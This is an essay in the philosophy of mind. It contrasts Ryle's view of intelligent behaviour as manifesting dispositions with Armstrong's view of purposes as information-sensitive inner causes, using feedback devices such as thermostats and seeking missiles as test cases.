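# Purposive action, mechanical feedback, and the dispute between Ryle and Armstrong over intelligent behaviour

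## The question and the ideas it needs

Purposive behaviour is behaviour directed at bringing about or maintaining some state of affairs. Opening the refrigerator to get a beer is purposive, and so is stamping one's feet to stay warm. Philosophers disagree about what makes such behaviour purposive, and about whether machines that correct their own course show it too. Gilbert Ryle of Oxford and D. M. Armstrong of Sydney gave opposed accounts, Ryle in 1949 and Armstrong in 1968. Three scientists based in America had proposed another account in 1943, drawn from the engineering of self-correcting machines.

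### Five cases

A ball rolls down a hillside and settles in a hollow. It may well end up in the same hollow if released from another spot on the slope, so its movement has a regular end point. But nothing in the ball registers where the hollow is, and if someone lays a plank across the slope, the ball stops at the plank.

When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the patient's own muscle makes the lower leg kick. But if someone asks the patient why he kicked, the natural reply is that his leg kicked and he didn't.

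A thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it is warm enough. Leaving a window open makes the heating run longer.

A missile with a heat-sensitive seeker in its nose steers towards an aircraft's engine and turns when the aircraft turns. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) used a similar case, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, as their example of a machine that is purposeful in its own right.

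The fifth case is a man setting out for the pub. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind*, Armstrong describes himself as setting his face toward the public house. Stoljar, in *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*, adds a route through Sydney, out of the front door, down one road and right into the next. A single desire starts these movements and keeps them going. If the man finds a street closed, he takes another, and if he hears that the pub has shut, he will probably turn back.

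Nearly everyone would say that the man acts and the ball does not. The knee jerk is slightly harder to classify. *Two kinds of purposive action*, a paper on how psychologists and philosophers explain behaviour, groups reflexes and learnt responses to stimuli as response behaviour. It contrasts them with purposive actions, which normally happen only when they fulfil a purpose of the agent's. The knee jerk does not meet that condition, because it happens whether or not it serves anything the patient wants.

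People disagree about the thermostat and the missile. Both share the feature that seemed to distinguish the man from the ball, since what they do changes as their situation changes relative to the goal. Yet few people would seriously say that the thermostat is trying to keep them warm.

### Two questions, and why one tests the other

Two questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether behaviour is intelligent or purposive because of its cause or because of the dispositions it manifests. The second is whether a feedback mechanism meets the condition set by the right answer to the first. A philosopher can hold a firm view about human action without having an opinion about thermostats. Engineers can also describe a thermostat completely without taking sides on human action.

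The question about machines still tests theories about people. A theory of purposive behaviour has to cover everything that people do on purpose, and they do much of it with very little thought. In Armstrong's example, which Stoljar discusses, a driver on a long, monotonous road "comes to" and realises that he has driven many miles without any consciousness of driving. All that time he kept the car on the road, and he may have changed gear or braked. A theory that requires conscious deliberation leaves him out, so the theorist drops that requirement. The theorist also drops the requirement that the agent be able to put the purpose into words, because infants and dogs cannot. The theory then requires only a state inside the agent that produces movement and adjusts it to circumstances, and a thermostat has such a state.

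The difficulty is just as serious for a theory framed in terms of belief and desire. *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, an essay on how people explain one another's behaviour, starts from the idea that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. The essay illustrates this with a thermostat, which closes its switch because it "wants" a warmer room and "thinks" that a closed switch will produce one. The quotation marks signal a reservation, but the thermostat fits the pattern. According to the essay, a vending machine does not, so not every device fits the pattern.

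A theorist who reaches this point can accept that the thermostat has a purpose in a very minimal sense, or can add a condition that excludes it. Adding conditions is risky, because requiring language or reflection, for example, would also exclude the dog and perhaps the driver. Conflicting with the ordinary judgement about thermostats does not prove a theory wrong, because that judgement is not secure enough. Someone with good independent reasons for a theory may use it to decide the doubtful cases, but must decide them and explain on what grounds.

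### The terms

Rosenblueth and colleagues used *behaviour* for any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, so in their sense the ball behaves as much as the man does. An *action* is something an agent does, as opposed to something that happens to him or in him. One common sign of an action is that it can be explained with "in order to". In *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions*, Alston takes that phrase as the standard form of a purposive explanation, as in "he got up early in order to get some yard work done". He points out that other wordings give essentially the same information, such as "because he wanted to get the work done" or "because he thought it would be a good time to do it". These wordings mention a want or a thought, while the "in order to" wording mentions only a goal. Much of the disagreement between Ryle and Armstrong is about whether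 the want and the thought cause him to get up.

Action and purposive behaviour may not be the same thing. A person humming idly is arguably performing an action, though without a goal, and Armstrong titled the last section of his first chapter on the will "Need all actions be purposive?" Conversely, someone could grant that a missile's flight is purposive and still deny that the missile is an agent performing an action.

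The word *purpose* can mean a goal, which is the state of affairs that behaviour is directed at. It can also mean the use for which somebody made a thing, as when a clock has the purpose of telling the time. Armstrong uses it to mean an inner state of the agent, such as an intention or a desire. A clock has a purpose in the second sense but does not behave purposively, because its hands go round in an orderly way without working towards any final condition.

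Some goals are events and some are continuing conditions, a distinction Stoljar takes from Armstrong. A desire to get a drink normally disappears once the person learns that he has one, but a desire to be warm tends to give way to a desire to stay warm once he learns that he is warm. The missile's goal is like getting a drink, and the thermostat's is like being warm.

*Intelligent behaviour*, as Ryle used the phrase, is behaviour done with care, skill or wit, so that an onlooker can judge it clever or stupid. It has nothing to do with IQ, and it is not quite the same as purposive behaviour. A man can walk to the pub with a clear purpose and still go about it stupidly, by taking a needlessly long route. Some of the disagreement between Ryle and Armstrong comes from a difference of topic, since Ryle's account is mainly about what makes a performance intelligent and Armstrong's is mainly about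 what makes it purposive. Most of it comes from what each account implies about whether a person's visible behaviour must have an inner cause.

A *disposition* is a property that we ascribe by saying what its bearer would do in certain conditions. To call glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck, and a pane can be brittle without ever breaking. The shattering is the *manifestation* of the brittleness, and the molecular bonding that makes the glass brittle is its *categorical basis*. A *cause* is an event or state that brings about something distinct from itself, as the blow of a stone brings about the shattering. Philosophers dispute whether the brittleness is also a cause. This matters because Ryle explained intelligent behaviour by dispositions, whereas Armstrong explained purposive behaviour by an inner cause that responds to information.

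*Negative feedback* is an arrangement in which the gap between a measured value and a set value drives a change that reduces the gap. With the thermostat, a sensor measures the temperature of the room, say 17 degrees, and the householder has fixed a set point of 20. The difference of three degrees is the error. The error switches on the heating, which is the correction, and the room warms. The sensor then measures again, and the heating switches off when the error has gone. In the missile, the sensor is the seeker, and the error is the angle between the missile's heading and the direction of the target. The set point is an angle of zero, and the fins make the correction.

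Devices of this kind are very old. *The Things We Do*, a book about purposive behaviour, describes the water clock of Ktesibios, which needed a steady flow of water to measure time. Water runs faster from a full vessel than from a half-empty one, so Ktesibios had to keep the level constant while water ran out into the clock. The cistern of a flush toilet solves a similar problem with a float, which opens a valve as the water drops and closes it as the water rises.

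Negative feedback is called "negative" because the correction opposes the error. In positive feedback, as in certain electrical amplifiers, some of the output returns and adds to the input, and nothing gets corrected. Even in a system built for negative feedback, the feedback can become positive. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine built to follow a moving light. It overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and swings ever more widely until it misses the light.

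The ball on the hillside has no sensor and no set point, so it has no feedback in this sense. The knee jerk is harder to classify, because the reflex that produces it normally helps to hold a muscle at a steady length by resisting any stretch, which is a form of negative feedback. If purpose were nothing more than feedback, the case for attributing a purpose to the patient's leg would be stronger than most people would expect.

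### Three theories of mind

Cartesian dualism, named after René Descartes, is the view that a person consists of a body and a mind, which are different kinds of thing. The body is in space, obeys mechanical laws, and can be observed by anyone. The mind is outside space, is not subject to those laws, and is directly observed only by its owner. Yet each affects the other. On this view, the man acts because an act of will in his mind sets his legs going, and the missile does not act because no mind moves its fins. It is harder to explain how something outside space could move a leg, or how anyone could tell that a mind was moving another person's legs. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) called dualism "the official doctrine" and ridiculed it as the myth of the ghost in the machine. He thought dualists had modelled the mind on a machine while denying that it was one, because they treated mental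 processes as causes just like mechanical ones except that they were not physical.

Philosophical behaviourism holds that to say someone believes, wants or intends something is to say how he behaves or would behave in various circumstances. Talk about the mind therefore describes patterns in behaviour that anyone can observe, and not a ghost inside the body. In the 1950s, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised what became the standard objection. *Materialism, Then and Now* (Godfrey-Smith 2018) sets out Geach's version. Ryle had written of a gardener's rain-expecting behaviour. Geach replied that we can recognise such behaviour only by assuming that the gardener wants his garden to do well, since a disgruntled servant who hoped to see it ruined would expect the same rain and behave differently. A behavioural account of belief therefore has to mention desire, and vice versa. Godfrey-Smith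 thinks the objection counts against Armstrong as well.

Most textbook histories count Ryle as a behaviourist. Julia Tanney, in the critical essay that opens the 2009 edition of Ryle's book, denies that he held any of the main tenets now associated with behaviourism. She argues that behaviourism offers definitions of mental words, and that Ryle did not think it was philosophy's job to supply them. On either reading, he rejected the idea that a hidden inner process is what makes intelligent behaviour intelligent.

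Central-state materialism holds that mental states are states of the central nervous system, in effect brain states. Armstrong argued for it in two steps. He first analysed the concept of a mental state as primarily that of a state of the person apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour. He then appealed to science, which finds that the states that bring about such behaviour are brain states. Armstrong kept a good deal of behaviourism in this account. Godfrey-Smith notes that he praised the behaviourists lavishly and thought that any final view of the mind must be reconciled with theirs. But they had identified the mind with behaviour or dispositions to behave, whereas Armstrong identified it with the inner cause of behaviour.

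The first step of the argument leaves open what the inner state is made of. In the preface to the paperback edition, Armstrong accepted that different physical states could play the same mental role, and said that he had always accepted this once the question came up. So on his theory, a missile's lack of a brain is not enough to show that it has no purposes.

### The order of events

The cybernetic paper came first. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces it to Norbert Wiener's war work with Julian Bigelow on a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach its target, so the gunner has to aim where the aircraft will be, and the predictor was meant to forecast that position from tracking data. The paper appeared in *Philosophy of Science* in January 1943, with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth as its first author, and defined purposeful behaviour controlled by negative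 feedback as "teleological". It became one of the founding documents of cybernetics, the study of control and complex systems, which flourished from the late 1940s into the 1960s.

Ryle's book followed in 1949. It attacked a view that was three centuries old, partly to demonstrate a philosophical method Ryle had been recommending since the 1920s. The theory that mental states are brain states took its modern form over the next decade, in papers by U. T. Place in 1956 and J. J. C. Smart in 1959. Armstrong's 1968 book extended that theory into a general account of the mind, with two chapters on the will. A section of the first is titled "Ryle's Infinite regress". Later in the same chapter, Armstrong used the engineers' vocabulary, writing that for a train of thought to be purposive, information about the current state of affairs must be "fed back to the driving force" behind it.

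## Ryle: intelligent behaviour manifests dispositions

In the introduction to *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle wrote that he had no new information to give about minds. Teachers, magistrates, novelists and parents already judge other people's intelligence and motives well enough, and they know how to correct their mistakes. But they lack a clear view of how the concepts they use for this are related. He compared them to people who know their way around their own parish but cannot draw a map of it.

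Ryle thought dualists were wrong to take words such as "careful" and "witty" to report hidden events behind the behaviour. He called this kind of error a category mistake, which means treating a thing as belonging to one logical type when it belongs to another. In one of his illustrations, a foreigner watching cricket for the first time sees who bowls, who bats and who keeps wicket, and then asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. It is nobody's job, because team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players bowl, bat and field. Ryle held that a man who does something intelligently, like a man who bowls keenly, is doing one thing in a certain way.

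### Knowing how and knowing that

Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so, such as that the Romans had a camp in a certain place, from knowing how to do something, such as tie a reef knot. We speak of learning and forgetting both, but we do not speak of believing how to tie a knot. We can ask what grounds a man has for thinking that the Romans camped there, but not what grounds he has for his skill at cards. Stupidity also differs from ignorance, since a well-informed person can be silly. To call someone shrewd or silly is to say what he can or cannot do, whatever facts he knows.

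Many philosophers had treated knowing how as a by-product of knowing that. According to what Ryle called the intellectualist legend, anyone who acts intelligently first considers the relevant rules or instructions and then carries them out. On this view, a chef recites the recipe to himself before he cooks. Ryle agreed that people often plan before they act, and that a chess player may need time to do it, but he denied that they have to. A witty man cannot state the rules by which he makes his jokes, and people argued soundly before Aristotle wrote down the rules of sound argument. Ryle's main objection was that the legend leads to an infinite regress. People can also consider rules cleverly or stupidly, so considering them intelligently would require first considering further rules, and so on.

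Ryle's positive account starts with a boy learning chess. The boy learns the rules by heart and at first has to go over them before he moves. Soon he makes the permitted moves and objects to forbidden ones without thinking of the rules, and in time he may even lose the ability to state them. Another boy picks up the game by watching and never hears the rules. Both boys know how to play. A boy shows whether he knows the rules by what he does on the board, so one who could only recite them would not know how to play.

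Getting things right is not enough for intelligence, however. A beginner may make a legal move by accident. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs without a fault, but we do not call either of them intelligent. Ryle wrote, "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them." He meant that the agent is ready to notice and correct lapses, to repeat and improve on successes, and to learn from other people's example, not that the agent consults the criteria. An ordinary clock is an easy case for this test because it does not detect its own errors.

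### The clown who trips on purpose

Ryle's best-known example is a clown who trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, except that he does it on purpose, after much rehearsal, at the right moment, where the children can see him, and without hurting himself. A film of the two falls might show no difference. Ryle still holds that the clown's cleverness lies in the tumbling itself, as an exercise of skill, and not in a second performance hidden in his head.

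Ryle accepted that a camera could miss the difference between a clown's deliberate fall and an accidental one, but he denied that the difference must therefore be a hidden mental event. The spectators admire the visible fall as the exercise of a skill. A skill is a disposition, not an event, so it is not the kind of thing a camera could record or fail to record, just as the habit of talking loudly is neither loud nor quiet. Ryle wrote that tripping on purpose is both a bodily and a mental process, but that it is one process. The clown does not first form the purpose of tripping and then trip as a result.

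To judge whether a performance was skilful, an onlooker therefore has to look at other performances. A soldier who hits the bull's eye may have been lucky. If he has the skill, he can hit it or come close again when the wind rises or the target moves. If his second shot misses, the next few will probably get closer. He checks his breathing before he fires, and he can tell the man beside him what allowance to make for the wind. No single piece of this evidence settles the matter, but Ryle thought that a modest collection usually does. A drunkard playing chess may make the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. Spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he could not say what threat he had just met.

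A critic may infer an inner cause from this evidence of skill, as doctors infer a disease from its symptoms. Ryle answered that people could not have learnt to use words like "clever" as reliably as they do if correct use depended on events that only the clever person could observe. Tanney extends the argument to brain events, which others could in principle observe but nobody consults before calling a remark witty. She also considers the reply that a theory of inner causes describes what mental words refer to and need not match the way people apply them. Biologists discovered in this way that DNA plays the role ascribed to genes. She responds that such a theory must still bear some relation to the ordinary grounds for calling people clever, or it would no longer be a theory of cleverness. That demand is fair, but it does not rule out inner causes, because a theorist could accept the ordinary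 grounds in full and add that a brain state explains why the soldier keeps hitting the target.

### Habits, skills and dispositions with many manifestations

Ryle called the simplest dispositions single-track, because their manifestations are nearly uniform. Brittle glass shatters, and a habitual pipe smoker fills, lights and draws on a pipe. Other dispositions have indefinitely many different manifestations. A hard object resists being bent out of shape, gives a sharp sound when struck, hurts anyone who walks into it, and makes a ball bounce.

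The qualities of mind that interested Ryle are mostly of this second kind. To show what sort of pride the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* had, Jane Austen had to describe her actions, words, thoughts and feelings in many situations, because no single reaction was typical of it. Ryle said the same of belief. Philosophers who recognised that "believe" is a dispositional verb still looked for one characteristic act of believing, and because they never observed it, they concluded that it happened inside the head. But a skater who assures everyone, including himself, that the ice will bear still has doubts if he keeps to the edge of the pond, calls his children away from the middle and keeps an eye on the lifebelts.

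Ryle also distinguished habits from intelligent practices among acquired dispositions. He held that when someone acts from pure habit, each performance is a copy of the ones before, whereas in an intelligent practice earlier performances change later ones. An adult walks along a pavement without minding his steps. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, in a high wind, tests his footholds and saves his strength. If a new way of placing his feet works, he uses it again, so he is walking and teaching himself to walk at the same time. Recruits acquire the habit of sloping arms by drill, repeating the same motions until they could do them asleep. They learn to shoot and to read maps by training, in which criticism and example develop their own judgement.

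In practice, habit and intelligence are mixed. Ryle himself said that training includes plenty of drill. Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, goes further and argues that solving new problems depends on a base of automatic reflexes and habits, which make it possible to perform any skill smoothly. The mountaineer can attend to the ice partly because he keeps his balance without having to attend to it. So the distinction applies better to aspects of an action than to the whole action, and the man walking to the pub acts from habit in some respects and intelligently in others.

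### Taking care

Carefulness raises a difficulty for the whole account because, as Ryle saw, "careful" cannot simply name a disposition. A man who knows French still knows it while asleep, because he would understand a French newspaper if he woke and read one, but he cannot drive carefully while asleep. Paying attention starts and stops at particular times, and it can be tiring. A teacher can tell a pupil to pay attention, but it would make no sense to order the pupil to be likely to do something.

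Ryle also did not think that taking care was a second activity alongside driving. Someone who hums as he walks can stop walking and go on humming, but a driver cannot hand over the controls and go on taking care. Ryle argued that a statement such as "he is driving carefully" both describes what is happening and lets us predict what the driver would do. Place cites Ryle's favourite parallel, the statement that a bird is migrating. This means that the bird is flying south, say, and that it is disposed to keep going until it reaches a warmer climate. The careful driver has not foreseen the donkey that runs into the road, but he is ready for it, and his readiness shows in how he handles the car even when nothing unusual is happening.

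Place had attacked this part of the theory in 1954, two years before he argued that consciousness is a process in the brain. A beginner can pay close attention to what he is doing and still do it badly because he has not learnt how. A skilled player who attends to the feeling in his arm instead of the approaching ball will probably miss. So paying attention to one's performance cannot be the same as being disposed to perform well. Place concluded that "attending" and "observing" refer to something going on inside the person. He considered this a small correction because he still treated intelligence, belief and motives as dispositions. It seems larger in the case of the mountaineer, who can adjust his steps to the ice only if he takes in what the ice is like, which on Place's view is an inner process.

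### "He boasted from vanity"

Suppose a man boasts to a stranger, and we say that he did it from vanity. Ryle took this to mean that the man does whatever he thinks will win other people's admiration and envy whenever he finds a chance to, and that the boast was an instance of this pattern. Another reading is that a feeling or impulse of vanity occurred in him and caused the boast.

Ryle gave several arguments for his reading. If vanity were a recognisable feeling, the vain man would feel it constantly and would be the first to know that he was vain, when in fact he is usually the last. A student who works at logic because it interests him may feel no pangs of interest. Even if he felt one every twenty minutes, he would still be working from interest in between. And no observer could establish that a feeling had caused someone else's action, yet people do find out one another's motives. A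 man who gives up a well-paid post for a humble government job in wartime may be acting out of patriotism or to avoid military service. He may not be frank if we ask him, so we consider which motive fits the rest of what he says and does.

Alston took "in order to" explanations as the standard form of purposive explanation, and they fit the same scheme. A man digging in a ditch says he is looking for the larvae of a certain insect. He wants the larvae in order to find out what they live on, and he wants to know that in order to test an idea about natural selection. Ryle observed that each answer puts a narrower interest under a broader one, rather as scientists bring a special law under a general one, and that the man is not listing earlier and earlier events.

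Ryle still accepted that actions have causes. A man passes the salt to his neighbour out of politeness, but his politeness does not explain why he passes it at that moment. He passes it then because he heard his neighbour ask for it. Ryle held that such causes are familiar and usually public, and he denied that the politeness is another cause working alongside them.

The best-known objection is that a person can boast from vanity once without being vain. Elizabeth Anscombe raised it against Ryle in *Intention* (1957), and Alvarez accepts it in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions* (2015). People sometimes act out of character. We also call someone generous because he has acted from generosity often enough, so he must be able to act from generosity before he has the trait. If we say that John joined the tennis club because he is very ambitious, we ascribe a trait to him, but if we say only that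 his motive was ambition, we mean that he joined to get ahead, and it may have been the first time he did anything of the kind.

Alvarez agrees with Ryle that vanity is not an inner episode, but she suggests that words like "vanity" and "revenge" name patterns of explanation. Each pattern connects a goal, a belief about how to reach it, and an action. To say that someone acted from revenge is to say that he wanted to harm a person because of some earlier harm, and believed that his action would do so. The pattern can be found in a single action, so he need not have a record of similar actions. It does include a want and a belief, but Donald Davidson had pointed out in 1963 that Ryle's own formula includes them too, since the boaster does whatever he *thinks* will bring him admiration. Ryle's treatment of motives therefore still relies on wants and beliefs to explain action, and he needs to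 show that they, like vanity, are dispositions.

Intelligent and purposive behaviour are also most closely connected at this point in Ryle's theory. In a passage that Alvarez quotes, he wrote that the actions people do from motives are the same actions that we can describe as more or less intelligent. Reflexes and pure habits belong to neither class. Walking to the pub by a needlessly long route still belongs to both, because we can criticise the choice of route as stupid.

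### Whether he was a behaviourist

In the last chapter of his book, Ryle predicted that people would stigmatise it as behaviourist, and added that this would do no harm. Much of the later disagreement about whether the label is accurate comes from writers meaning different things by it.

Place calls Ryle a special kind of behaviourist. American behaviourism was an account of how psychologists could do objective research, while the British version that Place finds in Ryle and Wittgenstein was a view about language. On this view, people can communicate with words only if speakers can teach them by pointing to things that both teacher and learner can observe, so the main job of psychological words is to describe and account for what people publicly say and do. Place counts anyone who accepts that conclusion as a behaviourist in the British sense.

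Tanney considers a more demanding doctrine usually attributed to Ryle, that every statement about someone's mind can be translated into a set of statements about what that person would do in various circumstances. Such a translation would fail because the list of circumstances is endless, and because some of them would involve the person's state of mind, which makes the translation circular. Tanney argues that Ryle conceded both problems in print. He said that unpacking such dispositions would take an infinite series of statements, and he included thoughts and feelings among the things that showed the Austen heroine's pride. It would be odd for him to attempt the translation while stating, in the same pages, the facts that defeat it.

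She also argues that behaviourists define too narrowly what people can observe. A referee sees that a player has scored a goal, while a spectator who has sharper eyes but does not know the rules sees only a ball going between two posts. When Ryle said that we can see intelligence in what people do, he meant the kind of seeing the referee does, so he did not need to reduce the clown's joke to movements of the clown's limbs.

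Ryle did not deny that people have private experiences either. He wrote that much ordinary thinking is silent monologue and that tunes run in people's heads. He added that a boy who does his sums aloud is thinking no less than one who does them silently. Place says that Ryle made such admissions reluctantly and did his best to minimise them, and Tanney reports that Ryle later thought he had gone too far in playing them down. She quotes A. J. Ayer's summary of Ryle's position, that inner planning may precede or accompany an intelligent performance but is not necessary for it. That claim is weaker than behaviourism and much harder to refute. Tanney seems to be right about translation, and her reading is compatible with Place's, since someone can hold that mental words are mainly for describing public conduct without offering to translate them.

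### What the gardener wants

Geach's objection in *Mental Acts* (1957) applies to either reading. The gardener in Ryle's example leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings, but these actions count as signs of expecting rain only if he has the usual wants. Geach also used the case of Samuel Johnson, who once did penance in the market place at Uttoxeter. He imagined Johnson standing there bareheaded until a threatened shower fell. Johnson would have been acting on his belief that it was going to rain, but an onlooker who did not know that he wished to do penance could not have told this from his behaviour, and might well have thought that he expected a dry afternoon.

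Conversely, Place notes that we cannot predict what someone will do from his wants alone, because we also need to know what he believes will satisfy them. If no belief or want has a characteristic behaviour of its own, it is hard to see how either could be a disposition to behave.

Place answers with Ohm's law, which states that the current through a conductor equals the voltage across it divided by its resistance. Twelve volts produces three amperes across four ohms but two amperes across six ohms, and twenty-four volts across eight ohms also produces three amperes. So we need both the voltage and the resistance to work out the current, and we cannot work out either of them from the current alone. Place still treats voltage and resistance as dispositional properties, which together determine the current. A belief and a want could likewise be dispositions that together determine what a person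 does.

Ryle came close to saying this himself. In his fifth chapter he said that someone who knows the ice is thin will tend to skate warily, provided he cares how thick it is. He omitted this condition when he described someone who merely believes the ice is thin, but Geach's cases show that it is needed there too.

Place's reply shows that beliefs can be dispositions even though no belief produces behaviour by itself. It does not help to define belief in terms of behaviour alone, since the definition would still have to mention wants. In practice, an engineer can connect the conductor to a battery of known voltage and calculate its resistance from the current, whereas someone watching Johnson has no known quantity to start from and must work out his beliefs and wants together. The observer can do this by watching Johnson on other days, when he perhaps puts on his hat at the first drops,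 and by asking him what he is doing there.

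## Armstrong: a purpose is a cause that responds to information

Ryle denied that a clown first forms the purpose of tripping and then trips as a result. Armstrong thought purposes work roughly this way. He held that a purpose is a state inside the agent that makes him move and keeps guiding his movements in light of what he learns. But Armstrong accepted much of what Ryle and other behaviourists had said about mental words, and he built his theory on it.

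### What he kept of behaviourism

Armstrong read Ryle as a behaviourist who seemed to refuse the label only because he gave it a very narrow meaning. Armstrong also credited behaviourists with many successful analyses of particular concepts. When we say a man thought fast, for example, we may mean only that he promptly did the right thing.

Armstrong kept this connection with behaviour by defining a mental state as a state of the person apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour. In a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, he added that certain stimuli also tend to produce some mental states, but made this a secondary part of the definition.

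The word "apt" matters because a mental state may sometimes produce no behaviour. A man may want a drink all evening but stay at his desk because he wants even more to finish his work. Armstrong called desires "essentially action-producing", but he allowed that other desires may prevent the action. The man's desire for a drink will probably still cause him to go out for one once he has finished.

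Armstrong's account can easily explain out-of-character actions, which caused trouble for Ryle. A man who never drinks may want a beer for ten minutes one hot evening and go out to get one. During those ten minutes he is in a state that causes him to go, so the explanation doesn't require him to have done anything similar before.

Pappas (1977), in *Armstrong's Materialism*, quotes Armstrong's remark that his analysis "does not entail, but neither does it exclude, Materialism". A dualist could accept the definition and add that the state belongs to a soul. Armstrong relied on science to exclude the soul. In a passage that opens *A Materialist Fallacy of Mind* (1970), he wrote that once we grant the definition, identifying mental states with brain states is nearly as good a bet as identifying the gene with DNA. But he was more certain that mental states exist than that they are physical. In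 his 1993 preface, quoted in Thomasson's *A Materialist Reconception of the Mind*, he wrote that he would reluctantly become a dualist if he became convinced that materialism left no room for mental states.

In *Introspection*, the fifteenth chapter of his book, Armstrong compares awareness of a desire to feeling pressure on the skin. He uses the comparison to answer a possible objection, that people know their own desires without seeming to detect the causes of their behaviour. A person can feel that something is pressing on his skin, and how hard, without knowing what it is. Feeling it press hard is only feeling that it is apt to move or distort the flesh. Similarly, a man can be aware that something in him inclines him towards the pub without knowing that it is a state of his brain.

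Thomasson notes that Armstrong expected perceptions, sensations and mental images to be hard to define by their effects on behaviour, and that by 1993 he was among those who wondered whether the theory "really captures the essence of mentality". Purposes suit the theory much better than sensations do. A definition of pain in terms of behaviour might not capture what pain is like, but it is hard to say what a purpose would be without a tendency to produce action.

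### Why a mental cause is not enough

In his first chapter on the will, Armstrong treats purposive activity "as activity with a mental cause". Having a mental cause distinguishes a walk to the pub from a knee jerk. But some behaviour with a mental cause is not purposive. For example, embarrassment makes a man blush, and he goes on blushing even when he knows that it gives him away.

Armstrong describes a purpose more fully as an "information-sensitive mental cause". As Stoljar explains, a purpose is a cause because it is apt to bring about behaviour, and it is information-sensitive because the agent's other beliefs and desires affect whether he has it and what form it takes. For example, a man's desire to get a drink lapses once he learns that he has one.

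Stoljar points out that beliefs are also sensitive to information in this way, since a person normally gives up a belief on learning that it is false. Embarrassment is too, because the man's embarrassment may pass when he learns that nobody heard his remark. So if the definition required only a mental cause that comes and goes with what the agent learns, it would still count the blush as purposive.

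The information must also affect how the agent pursues his goal. In *Introspection*, Armstrong writes that purposive physical behaviour "logically demands perception". The agent can adjust what he does to the circumstances only if he becomes aware of the situation as it develops and this awareness acts back on the cause of his behaviour. Armstrong regards such adjustment as essential to purposive behaviour. The blush fails this requirement because nothing the man learns makes him blush in a way that better serves some end.

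### The walk, step by step

Suppose a man at home wants to go to the pub. His desire moves him in a particular direction only when it combines with his beliefs about where he is and where the pub is. Together they make him get up, leave by the front door and turn down the road. If he believed the pub was in the other direction, the same desire would make him turn the other way.

The desire also keeps the walker going. A thrown stone flies on even if the thrower changes his mind, but the walker would stop or turn round if he lost the desire halfway, perhaps because he remembered a promise to stay sober. So the purpose is a state that lasts as long as the walk does, rather than a single act of will before the first step.

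He then comes to a barrier across the street. On Armstrong's account, perceiving the barrier means acquiring beliefs about his surroundings, in this case that he cannot get through. This belief combines with his purpose to make him take a side street. Where he goes next depends on his purpose as well as the barrier. A man bound for the station might take a different side street, and a man out for a stroll might go home.

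The walker and his situation affect each other. Armstrong describes this kind of relation in his opening chapter, where he uses a thermostat and a thermometer to explain two forms of dualism. A thermometer registers a room's temperature and barely affects it, whereas a thermostat both registers the temperature and changes it. The walker's perceptions likewise help to change what he perceives next.

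To look down the side street, he has to turn his head, which is also a purposive movement. *Introspection* argues that nobody can deliberately adjust a sense organ without perceiving what is happening to it. If that perception required the deliberate use of another sense organ, the series would never end. Armstrong concludes that some perceptions must occur without the deliberate use of any organ, and he thinks we perceive our own bodies this way. For example, a man can feel which way his head is turned without deliberately directing a sense organ at his neck.

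When the man sees that he has reached the pub, his desire to get there lapses and he stops walking. The desire lapses because he believes he has arrived, and Armstrong allows that perception can give us misinformation as well as information. If the man mistakes a hotel for the pub, he will stop there. If he passes the pub in thick fog without noticing it, he will keep walking.

The desire to be warm has no last stage of this kind, because it gives way to a desire to stay warm. That desire may produce no movement for an hour, until the person feels a draught and shuts the window. So a purpose can be present while the agent sits still, and it need not have an end point.

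### Means, attempts and idle wants

The walker goes down the road to reach the pub, and he goes to the pub to get a drink. On a causal account, his desire for the drink produces both stages because he believes each is a means to the next. Godfrey-Smith observes that a desire for an outcome, such as getting to work on time, could lead to almost any act, depending on what the person believes. But a few desires seem to be aimed at acts alone. Someone who wants to shut his eyes can do so without any belief about how to do it. Desires like this supply the last link between a distant goal and a bodily movement, because someone who had to find a means to every movement could never start.

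The same account covers attempts that fail. If the pub burnt down the day before, the walker has still tried to get there, because his purpose moved him and his perceptions corrected his route. This helps to explain how behaviour can be directed at a state of affairs that never comes about. The man's present desire can cause him to walk towards the pub, which a future visit that never happens could not do.

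Idle wants are harder to accommodate. Someone may want to have been born in another century without being disposed to do anything about it. Pappas reports that Armstrong treated a similar case, thinking that something is so without believing it, as secondary. On Armstrong's account, the person is in an inner state that we can describe only by its resemblance to the state he would be in if he did believe it. Armstrong discussed idle wants in a parallel way, which makes the wants that can move us the basic ones. This is reasonable for a theory of purpose, but it requires an idle want to resemble an active one in some respect other than its effects.

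The theory could cover idle humming if the person has a desire simply to hum, like the desire to shut one's eyes. But people often hum without noticing that they have started. If no desire produced the humming, it was not purposive on this theory, though it may still have been an action.

### How beliefs and purposes depend on each other

Armstrong explains purposes partly through beliefs, because a purpose adjusts behaviour to what the agent believes. Under his general definition, a belief should itself be a state apt to bring about a certain sort of behaviour. But what a belief leads someone to do depends on his purposes, as Geach's story of Johnson standing bareheaded in the market place showed. We therefore seem to need an understanding of each before we can understand the other.

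Godfrey-Smith presses this difficulty against Armstrong by imagining a quiz show contestant who believes that Baltimore is in Maryland and has to answer yes or no with a million dollars at stake. The contestant may still give the wrong answer because he suspects a trick or fears that the money will corrupt him. Godfrey-Smith argues that we cannot treat this as interference with the belief's normal effect, because no piece of behaviour is the normal effect of believing that Baltimore is in Maryland.

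Armstrong saw part of the problem and conceded that a perception does not itself tend to produce behaviour. He compared acquiring a perception to acquiring a key. A baby who can see the difference between a green block and a blue one can sort them if it wants to, just as someone with a key can open the door if he wants to. Godfrey-Smith replies that this gives up the original definition. He seems to be right, since a key that stays in a drawer is not apt to bring about the opening of a door, though nobody could open the door without it.

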